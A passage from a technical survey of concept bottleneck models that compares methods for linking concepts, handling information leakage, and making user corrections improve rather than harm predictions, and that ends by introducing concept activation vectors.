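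Park calls this rule a heuristic, and in this example it greatly exaggerates the evidence. A stochastic CBM draws each concept at random, with a probability set by its score, so a concept with a score of −1 is still present 27% of the time. Its presence is only weak evidence that the score was higher. An exact probability calculation on the same model would raise the probability of late stage from about 0.40 to 0.49 (it starts slightly above 0.38 because it allows for uncertainty in the score). The heuristic also changes the stage score by the same amount when a user merely confirms a prediction. If the grade score is already 3, confirming high grade still moves the stage score by about 2.1, whereas the exact calculation moves it by 0.05.

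In practice, the large steps often helped. On CUB, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that a wider region worked slightly better, possibly because the concepts in that dataset are closely linked. Before corrections, the stochastic CBM correctly identified 69.9% of CUB birds, about the same as the autoregressive model, and ran as fast as a standard CBM. With few corrections, it was more accurate than all the other models tested.

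The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of concepts. A model with 112 concepts needs 6,328 variances and covariances per image, and one with 892 concepts needs about 400,000. A variant learns a single set for all images, which users can inspect as one table of links. On photographs, this variant performed worse than the version that predicts a new set for each image. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to add the covariances to an existing CBM without retraining the whole model.

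### Searching for the combination that fits best

In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) use three networks to score how well an image, its concepts and its label fit together. One compares the image with a possible label, one compares the image with possible concepts, and one compares the concepts with the label. Each outputs an energy, which is lower for a better fit. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. When someone corrects a concept, the model holds that concept fixed and searches again, so the other concepts can change too.

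The main test was how often the model predicted every concept in an image correctly. On CUB, it did so for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model and 36.4% for a standard CBM, even though all three predicted about 96% to 97% of individual concepts correctly. On CelebA, where each photograph has its own labels, the figures were much closer, at 47.8%, 45.7% and 38.1%. Much of the larger gain on CUB therefore probably comes from its images sharing labels.

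After the same share of concepts was corrected, the energy-based model's concepts were more accurate than those of the other models, but its species predictions were less accurate. Xu and colleagues explain that the other models have a strict bottleneck, so correct concepts affect the label more. In the energy-based model, the image also affects the label directly. Removing this direct route reduced accuracy on CUB species from 81.2% to 72.6%, while using it alone achieved 82.5%.

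### Hidden types behind the concepts

Park's latent class CBM (2026) assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, and that concepts are independent within a type. The model predicts the probability of each type from the image. Correcting one concept changes these probabilities, which changes the predictions for the other concepts.

Thoresen's explanation of the link between grade and stage, that some tumours progress faster, fits this design. Suppose there are two equally common types. In fast-growing tumours, high grade and late stage each have a probability of 95%, and in slow-growing ones each has a probability of 5%. When a pathologist reports high grade, the probability of the fast type becomes

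$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

The probability of late stage then rises from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91. This update is exact and needs no search or sampling. In Park's timing test, revealing ten concepts in each of 512 images took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for a stochastic CBM.

The model finds the types without type labels, by identifying typical combinations of concepts. In CUB, one type included several blackbirds, the American crow and the groove-billed ani, which belong to different families but are all uniformly black.

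The table shows Park's results when a simulated user always corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 50%. The last three columns show label accuracy averaged over the whole series of corrections.

| Model | CUB, no corrections | CUB, five corrections | CUB, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
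| Energy-based CBM | 69.7% | not reported | 86.3% | 75.3% | 33.3% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

The result after five corrections is striking, but CUB is an unusually favourable test because images of the same species share the same concept labels. A few well-chosen corrections can nearly identify the species, and the species determines the remaining labels.

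The energy-based model's average on CIFAR-100 was below the 37.6% it achieved with no corrections, so correct answers made it less accurate overall.

Some of the latent class CBM's advantage came from its training. Park also trained its label predictor directly on the true concepts, which prepares it for corrected values, but didn't do this for the other models in the main comparison. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, giving the stochastic CBM the same training cut the gap between the two models' averages from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. When neither model had this training, the stochastic CBM was slightly ahead. The clearest evidence that the hidden types themselves help comes from varying their number. On CIFAR-100, the average was 44.8% with one type (which removes the links), 48.9% with ten and 51.2% with 200.

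Representing the links didn't cause leakage about the label in Park's tests. Park shuffled the concept labels between images before training, which made the concepts meaningless, and the latent class CBM's accuracy dropped to about chance. The stochastic CBM still reached 5% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%.

### Links chosen by an expert

A person can also specify the links, as in CREAM, a design introduced in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). An expert draws a graph showing which concepts may influence which other concepts and labels, and the model then removes every connection the graph doesn't allow. In FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, for example, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". The expert can also mark concepts as mutually exclusive, so that raising the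 probability of one lowers the others.

Each concept in CREAM has its own hidden input and also receives the hidden inputs of the concepts that lead to it. When someone corrects "clothes", the model computes the hidden input that would have produced the corrected value, then uses it to recalculate "tops" and the label. Each concept must have a single hidden value so that this computation has only one answer.

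The main test of the graph used eight FashionMNIST concepts that don't contain enough information to identify every label, so a predictor given their true values was right 60% of the time. A standard CBM reached 91.2%, which was possible only through leakage, while CREAM without a side channel reached 57.1%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the links between concepts but let every concept influence every label, accuracy rose to 90.3%, or 67.6% if they also enforced mutual exclusion. Restricting which concepts each label could use therefore stopped the leakage they measured, and the links between concepts contributed less.

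On CUB, CREAM with a side channel predicted species with 72.9% accuracy, close to a standard CBM's 73.8%, and predicted concepts more accurately (86.8% against 80.9%). The autoregressive CBM had the highest concept accuracy (94.2%) but the lowest species accuracy (67.0%).

Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested two models based on causal graphs. Causal CGM, by Dominici and colleagues, can learn its graph from data or use one that a person supplies. C²BM, by Felice and colleagues, requires a graph without loops and linear relations between concepts. The table gives label accuracies on FashionMNIST with a complete set of eleven concepts, and on CelebA, where the models predicted smiling from seven other attributes.

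| Model | FashionMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 92.0% | 79.3% |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 67.9% | 81.7% |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 90.3% | 81.5% |
| C²BM | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| CREAM | 92.4% | 80.9% |

On CelebA, learning the graph worked as well as supplying it, but on FashionMNIST it worked much worse, so a learned graph isn't a dependable replacement for an expert's. C²BM's accuracy on CelebA improved only after more than five of the seven concepts had been corrected. Neither causal model ran on CUB, because Causal CGM was too slow for that many concepts and C²BM couldn't use a graph with links in both directions.

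### Correlation and cause

An arrow in a model's graph doesn't have to represent a cause. In CREAM's graph for CelebA, arrows run from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes" and from the facial attributes to "smiling". In a real face, the influence mostly runs the other way, because smiling lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Kalampalikis and colleagues don't claim that their graphs are causal and use causality only as an analogy.

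Whether one concept causes another doesn't matter for correcting a prediction. Narrow eyes are evidence of a smile whichever causes the other, and high grade is evidence of late stage even if neither causes the other. The autoregressive, stochastic, energy-based and latent class models all represent this kind of evidence.

The direction matters when a user wants to know what changing the concept itself would do. A treatment that shrank a tumour wouldn't necessarily make its cells look more normal, but a model of correlations would predict a lower grade from the smaller size. As with the metal bar, a correlation alone can't show the effect of such a change.

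Knowing the cause can also help when applying a model to a new population. In the example with two tumour types, the correlation between grade and stage is 0.81 if half the tumours are fast-growing. If only a tenth are, it falls to about 0.61, although neither type has changed. A model with the right types would need only their new proportions, while a model of the correlation would have to estimate it again. But the types in a latent class CBM are whatever combinations help predict the concepts, and they may not correspond to causes.

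### When a correct answer spreads an error

A learned link may be an artifact of the dataset. For example, a model that has learned from CelebA to link beards with neckties will raise its estimated probability of a necktie whenever a user confirms a beard, even in a photograph taken at a beach.

The damage can outweigh the benefit of the original correction. Suppose a scan indicates an 80% probability of early stage, and a pathologist then correctly reports high grade. A model trained on data where grade and stage agree 90% of the time treats high grade as nine-to-one evidence for late stage. Combined with the scan's four-to-one evidence for early stage, this gives odds of nine to four for late stage, or 69%, so the model switches its answer to late stage. If grade and stage are unrelated in the new hospital, only the scan was relevant, and the new answer is wrong in 80% of such cases. A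 standard CBM would have kept early stage, the more likely answer.

Correcting one concept can introduce errors in others, even when the test data resemble the training data. On both CIFAR datasets, Park found that the stochastic CBM's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, while the latent class CBM's rose steadily. Park suggests that this happens because the stochastic model sets the corrected concept's score to a fixed value and shifts the other scores with it. If the corrected concept was very uncertain, the change is large and can shift other scores in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues saw a weaker version of the problem when they corrected CIFAR-10 concepts in random order. Concept accuracy improved at first but label accuracy did not, and they suspected that noisy labels from CLIP were the cause.

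Links are also harder to learn from fewer labels. With complete concept labels on CIFAR-100, the latent class CBM's average accuracy during corrections was 5.9 percentage points higher than the hard CBM's. When Park removed 70% of them from the training data, the advantage shrank to 1.1 points.

A link can spread a user's mistake in the same way. Park simulated users who gave the wrong answer 20% of the time on CUB. When the models treated every answer as correct, the hard CBM, which doesn't spread corrections, did slightly better (83.0%) than the stochastic CBM (82.7%) and the latent class CBM (82.3%). When Park gave the models the users' exact error rate, the latent class CBM rose to 93.7%, because it could give less weight to answers that didn't fit the others. The stochastic CBM rose only to 84.0%, and the hard CBM fell to 75.5%. Links can therefore help detect mistakes, but a hospital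 would have to estimate the error rate.

None of these experiments changed the correlations between concepts after training, which would be the most direct test of the objection. Xu and colleagues came closest by testing their energy-based model on birds with new backgrounds. It identified 58.4% of them, compared with 51.8% for the best CBM in Koh and colleagues' earlier experiment. But the birds were the same, so the links between their concepts still held. Xu and colleagues also took the CBM figures from the earlier paper instead of retraining those models, so other differences in the setup may explain part of the gain. A stronger test would train on correlated concepts and test on independent ones, as Heidemann and colleagues did with shapes, and also check whether each correction helped.

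If the links are stored separately from the concept detectors, a hospital could replace them when its patients differ from those in the training data. A stochastic CBM allows this in principle because a person can edit its covariances, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave such editing for future work. Editing the links wouldn't repair a grade detector that responds to stage, because its predictions for every new patient would still reflect the old correlation before anyone made a correction.

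## Is extra information in a concept's representation always harmful?

Updating the links between concepts doesn't help a hospital with a concept that nobody labelled. Suppose again that patients need intensive treatment only if their tumour is both high-grade and late-stage, and the hospital has labels for grade but not stage. Grade alone is an incomplete concept set, because it doesn't contain everything needed to predict the treatment. Of the thousand patients in the earlier example, 500 have high-grade tumours, and 450 of those need treatment. The best rule based on true grade is therefore wrong about 50 patients, an accuracy of 95%.

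The leaky grade score from earlier can do better because it also reflects the tumour's stage. It is 0.95 for high-grade, late-stage tumours and 0.75 for high-grade, early-stage ones, so a label predictor that recommends treatment above 0.85 is right every time. But once a pathologist confirms the grades and every high-grade score becomes 1, the model recommends treatment for all 500 patients, and its accuracy falls to 95%. If the model had stored the stage in a separate unit, confirming the grade would not have changed that unit, and accuracy would have stayed at 100%. Some researchers want to remove such extra information, while others want to store it where corrections can't overwrite it.

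### The cost of missing concepts

A concept set is complete if the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known, so that $I(Y;X \mid C) = 0$. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that complete sets are rare, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. For example, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles if its concepts don't include "scales". Letting a language model propose the concepts doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

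In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a CBM loses when concepts are missing. With all 112 concepts, a jointly trained CBM identified 71.0% of CUB birds, about as many as an ordinary network, but with a random quarter of the concepts it identified 56.5%. On Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, keeping only a tenth of the concepts reduced the CBM's accuracy from 87.5% to 76.3%.

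### Spare units

The hybrid CBM of Mahinpei and colleagues adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck. A single extra unit failed in their experiment described earlier, but adding more can restore accuracy. With a quarter of the CUB concepts, a hybrid CBM identified 72.1% of the birds.

However, correcting a hybrid CBM's concepts often has little effect on its accuracy, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models*. This is probably because training doesn't restrict the spare units to information that the concepts leave out. The spare units can store the grade as well as the stage, so the label predictor can ignore the unit for grade.

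### Two vectors for each concept

The same paper introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which has no separate spare units. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p$ that the concept is present:

$$\hat c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}.$$

Suppose the model gives a bone spur a probability of $p = 0.1$, so the mixture is 90% $c^-$. If a radiologist says the spur is there, the model sets $p$ to 1 and passes $c^+$ to the label predictor. Both vectors come from the image, so $c^+$ still carries information about this patient, unlike the value of 1 that a standard CBM would pass. Training also replaces each concept's prediction with its true value 25% of the time, and CEMs trained without this step respond much less to corrections.

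The vectors contain far more information than whether the named concept is present. For the concept "has white wings", birds with similar vectors tended to belong to the same species. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on 28 CUB concepts, then used a linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid CBM. They regard this as a sign of better concept representations. Leakage between concepts would also produce this result, although some of the accuracy must come from the real correlations in CUB's labels.

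CEMs also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than standard CBMs did. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it can also mean that the prediction doesn't come from the concepts.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

A radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in an x-ray that is too noisy for the model. Corrections should be most useful in such cases, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections helped CEMs much less on noisy images than on clean ones. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, a CEM was still less accurate on noisy images. A standard CBM reached the same accuracy on both, because full correction replaces all its scores with fixed values. In a CEM, the corrected vectors still come from the noisy image, a problem the researchers call *leakage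 poisoning*.

Their alternative, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for all images, $\bar c^{+}$, and a part computed from the image, $r^{+}(x)$. It reduces the second part when the model is unsure of the concept:

$$c^{+} = \bar c^{+} + \bigl(1 - H(p)\bigr)\,r^{+}(x).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in bits. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. Training also drops image-specific parts at random, and an additional loss trains the fixed parts to predict the label as well as possible when combined with the true concepts.

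The table gives label accuracy on ordinary test images, before any corrections. The CelebA task has 256 classes.

| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth | CelebA, six concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 25.4% |
| CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% | 24.2% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 35.4% |
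| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 34.9% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 35.6% |

MixCEM was therefore about as accurate as a CEM, and it responded far better to corrections on noisy images. With a tenth of the AwA2 concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's. The benefits were similar with blurred images and other kinds of distortion. Noisy images were still difficult for MixCEM, though. With a quarter of the CUB concepts and noise in 5% of pixels, it identified only 29.7% of birds before corrections, compared with 24.1% for the CEM.

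The method also needs someone who can still recognise the concepts, and it relies on the model's predictions being uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. A grade detector that has learned to use stage may make a confident prediction about a tumour whose grade and stage don't match, and MixCEM would then keep nearly all the extra information.

### The case for removing it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage results from how CBMs are trained. The concept loss requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from storing other information. A component could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

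Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that component $Z_j$ carries about the image beyond the true value of its concept. If this is zero, the component depends only on its concept and random noise. A grade component could still correlate with stage, but only because grade itself does. The penalty therefore allows correlations that come from real dependence between concepts, unlike a penalty on all the information that two components share.

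The quantity is hard to compute, so the researchers train the model to make each component predictable from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Random noise with a variance of 1 is added to each component, and the penalty then becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f_j(x) - t_j\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output before the noise and $t_j$ is the target. On this scale, the leaky grade scores of 0.95 and 0.75 correspond to outputs of about 2.9 and 1.1. The penalty is almost zero for the first and about 1.8 for the second, so training pushes both towards 3 and erases the difference that revealed the stage.

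To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant factors out of the concept set. They then measured the share of uncertainty about those factors that the model's components removed, beyond what the true values of the listed concepts already revealed. The table compares a standard CBM with minimal CBMs that had a weak or strong penalty.

| Dataset | Omitted information: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Label accuracy: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
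|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the two sets of rendered objects, the strong penalty removed all the omitted information, and the model lost most of its classification accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues say this drop shouldn't count against the method, because concept accuracy barely changed and the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts. It is fair to credit the model for no longer relying on that information, but few people would use a classifier that is right a quarter of the time. On photographs, the penalty removed much less. On CIFAR-10, even the strong version left about 95%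 of the omitted information in place.

Minimal CBMs also had better disentanglement and oracle impurity scores. When users corrected only some of the concepts, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally gained the most. Part of this advantage may come from the values used for corrections. Correcting a minimal CBM sets a component to 3 or −3, the values it was trained towards, whereas correcting a standard CBM sets a component to an unusually high or low value from its own past outputs.

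The penalty doesn't stop a model from using one concept to guess another. It measures the distance to a target that depends on the true grade, so using any clue to the grade lowers it. If a scan showed only the stage, and stage and grade matched in 90% of patients, the penalty would be lowest when the model output 2.4 for late-stage tumours and −2.4 for early-stage ones, which would make it the stage-based detector described earlier.

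### The case for controlling it

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but thinks trying to eliminate it makes models impractical. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the representation that stays the same when a user corrects the concepts, and $\bar C_i$ the part that changes when the user corrects concept $i$.

- Sufficiency means that $R$ supplies what the concepts lack: $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$.
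- Localisation means that the information about the label that comes from concept $i$ is in $\bar C_i$: $I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The subscript $-i$ stands for all the other concepts, and $R_i$ is the unchanged part of concept $i$'s own representation.

A model with one unit for grade and a spare unit for stage meets both conditions in the treatment example. If the spare unit also stored grade, the model would still have all the necessary information, but the grade unit would add no information. Localisation would fail, and correcting the grade unit might not change the predicted label.

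To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which is the label loss after every predicted concept has been replaced with its true value. His proof that this produces sufficiency is short. After full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts $C$ and the unchanged part $R$. The lowest loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label,

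$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

The model can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so it can reduce the loss further only by putting more of the missing information into $R$. However, the proof assumes localisation and doesn't show that training produces it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it does, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same concept a second time elsewhere.

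One experiment supports the hypothesis. An ordinary network was trained with the new loss but no concept loss, and some of its neurons were treated as concepts whenever the loss required true values. The network became responsive to corrections, and those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

### The test with 22 concepts

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM, which has little leakage, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 spare units and the new loss. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM, although their concept AUCs were almost equal (0.937 and 0.939). The hybrid also responded well to corrections, which the same design did not do without the new loss.

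He then compared the five inputs that each model's label predictor weighted most heavily for each species. The hybrid and the independent CBM had 4.31 of the five in common on average. Two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds shared slightly more, 4.45. Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

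One answer is that the largest weights don't show how much the other inputs matter in total. The hybrid has 500 spare units, whose small weights can add up, and a unit with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. The accuracy gap of nearly 26 percentage points had to come from somewhere other than the 22 concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept set, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But the independent CBM's concept scores fully determine its prediction, even when it is wrong, whereas a user who sees only the hybrid's concept scores can't work out why it chose a species.

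Much of the trouble with corrections seems to come from incomplete concept sets. When Espinosa Zarlenga used all 112 concepts, every leaky model he tested became more accurate as he corrected it, though some gained very little. The new loss also worked on four other concept sets, but better for some designs than others. On AwA2 with nine concepts, models whose corrections overwrite the leaked information started more accurate than an independent CBM, then lost accuracy after the first corrections.

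### Correct answers that make the prediction worse

The two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't guarantee that a correction will help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

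The proof uses a model with one known concept $C$ and one omitted factor $U$, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is $C + bU$, and $b$ can be any number above 1, such as 10. The spare unit doesn't store $U$ itself. It stores 0 if $U$ equals the *predicted* concept and 1 if it doesn't, so the label predictor needs the concept to work out $U$. Suppose the truth is $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, and the model wrongly predicts $C = 0$:

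| | Concept value | Spare unit | Inferred $U$ | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The correction fixes the concept but makes the model misread the spare unit, so the error grows from 1 to 10. If the model mispredicts the concept 1% of the time, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the spare unit falls short of perfect sufficiency by only 0.08 bits. Increasing $b$ can make the harm arbitrarily large.

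The theorem shows that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, but it is a weaker objection to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. That loss measures the error after full correction, so it would penalise this model heavily and favour one that stored $U$ directly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the concept representations can ensure useful corrections on its own, because they also depend on the label predictor.

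A more practical objection is that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case where a user corrects every concept. A doctor shown a hundred concepts will probably check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish *endpoint harm*, a higher label loss after correcting all the concepts, from *partial harm*, a higher loss after correcting only some. Partial harm can occur even with a complete concept set if the concepts are dependent. For example, correcting the grade but not the stage can produce a combination that was rare in the label predictor's training data. Designs that pass corrections on to related concepts, such as stochastic CBMs, may avoid some of these combinations.

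### Penalising each step that does harm

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a *monotonic loss*. During training, they choose a random set of concepts $S$ to correct, add one more concept $i$, and penalise any increase in the label loss $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\bigr].$$

If successive corrections take the loss from 0.50 to 0.47, then 0.52, then 0.40, the penalty counts only the 0.05 rise from 0.47 to 0.52. The penalty can change the spare units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by making those predictions worse.

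They first tested the idea on artificial data with five known concepts, where they could try all 120 orders of correction. With neither loss, 84% of the orders made the model worse at some point than it was before any correction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ mainly reduced endpoint harm and the monotonic loss mainly reduced partial harm, so the two worked best together.

Hybrid CBMs were trained on CUB with 80 sets of 50 concepts, and 512 random orders of correction were tried for each set. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ or the monotonic loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders, correcting only some of the concepts was still harmful at some point. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4% and cut the largest harm from partial correction from 0.0054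 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm tended to be greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained.

The harm was smaller than these percentages suggest. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the loss ever rose more than a hundred-millionth above its starting value. A rise of 0.0054 means the typical probability given to the correct species fell by about 0.5% of its value. But the figures are averages over the test images, so the harm to a single prediction could be much larger. Some of the harm may also come from noise in CUB's labels for individual images, which were used as the correct values.

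Training with the monotonic loss corrects concepts in a random order, whereas a doctor would choose which concepts to check. Some random combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts are also implausible. The researchers list both as limitations.

### When a missing concept makes the others conflict

Missing concepts can also distort how the known ones relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole always means getting further from the other, but the traveller can get closer to both by going down into the Earth. If the Earth's radius is 1 and distances are measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth, a traveller at the equator is 1.57 from each pole on the surface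 and 0.79 from each at half the radius. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two known concepts seem to contradict each other.

The researchers call depth a *frustrating* concept, and they detect such concepts by comparing signs. Depth is negatively related to both distances. Two negatives make a positive, so depth suggests that the distances should rise and fall together, whereas the known relation between them is negative. In general, let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two known concepts inside a model, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ their similarities to a hidden feature. The three are frustrated if

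$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2).$$

The strength of the frustration is the magnitude of $S_1 S_2$, so similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 give 0.30. Frustration means that the hidden feature pulls the known concepts in a direction their usual relation doesn't explain. It isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another.

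To find hidden features, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features without using labels. They weight their similarity score toward the directions that affect the predicted label. In a simulation of the travel example, the weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while an unweighted score didn't reliably distinguish them.

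They also derive how much a missing concept can lower accuracy under simple assumptions (linear relations and normal distributions). Suppose a label depends equally on one known and one hidden concept. For one choice of variances, the best prediction from the known concept alone is right 75% of the time if the two are independent. Accuracy rises to 81% if their correlation is 0.45, because the known concept also gives some information about the hidden one, and falls to 65% if it is −0.45, because the two tend to cancel out.

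In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made CBMs less accurate but did not do the same to ordinary networks. It also distorted the correlations between the predicted concepts, which could be mistaken for ordinary entanglement. Labelling the missing concept would then address the cause, which a penalty on the shared information would not do.

Parisini and colleagues tested the method on two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are inversely related but emotional intensity is positively related to both. The second was telling gulls from terns in CUB, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was lower when the model also learned the third, but the unweighted score did not change.

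The evidence from these tasks is weak. Each comparison uses ten overlapping splits of one dataset and has a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had also chosen the three concepts because their correlations formed a frustrated pattern. The tests therefore show that the score can respond to a missing concept that is already known, but they don't show that it can help a doctor discover one.

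## Can entangled concepts be separated in a network that is already trained?

Most networks in use have no concept layer, and a hospital that has bought one may be unable to retrain it. Researchers can still look for grade and stage inside the network, usually as directions in its internal space. If the two directions overlap, an explanation that mentions grade will partly reflect stage, and an edit meant to change grade will partly affect stage. The overlap may occur because the network stores the two concepts together. It may also come from the method used to find the directions, which can be misled by images in which grade and stage are correlated.

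### Finding a direction and using it

To fit a concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped", a researcher runs images with and without stripes through the network and records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images. A simpler version uses the difference between the average activity of the two sets. Either way, the dot product of an image's activity and the CAV gives a score for stripes.

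Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures whether a concept influences a class. The researcher nudges the network's activity for each zebra picture along the "striped" vector and checks whether the "zebra" score rises. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures for which it rises, and researchers compare it with the scores of vectors fitted to random images. Steering changes the activity by a larger amount. Adding the vector should insert the concept, and subtracting it should remove the concept.

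Suppose the vectors for grade and stage are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have a length of 1, and their cosine is 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Moving the activity two units along the grade vector raises the grade score by 2 and the stage score by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. To raise the grade score by 2 without changing the stage score, the researcher would have to move the activity about 3.3 units along (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the stage vector.

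It may still be possible to control concepts separately when their vectors overlap. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction that detects a concept from the direction in which the concept changes the network's activity. Grade and stage can change the activity in overlapping directions, but the detector for grade should be perpendicular to the direction in which stage changes it.

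### Overlap that comes from the data

Concept vectors computed as differences between averages can overlap even if the network keeps the concepts apart. Suppose it stores grade on one axis and stage on a perpendicular one, with 1 for high grade or late stage and 0 otherwise. Grade and stage agree in 90% of patients, so high-grade tumours average 0.9 on the stage axis and low-grade ones 0.1. Subtracting the low-grade average from the high-grade one therefore gives (1, 0.8) as the vector for grade. By the same reasoning, the vector for stage is (0.8, 1), and the two have a cosine of 0.98.

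*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) avoids this by fitting all the vectors together, in a single regression of the activity on every concept label. Each vector then shows how the activity differs when one concept changes and the other labelled concepts don't. In the tumour example, this recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1). On photographs of objects with 256 concepts, the root-mean-square cosine between two vectors fell from 0.171 to 0.111, so about a third of the overlap came from concepts occurring together. The regression can only account for concepts on the list, and the labels came from a language model.

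### Checking vectors for entanglement

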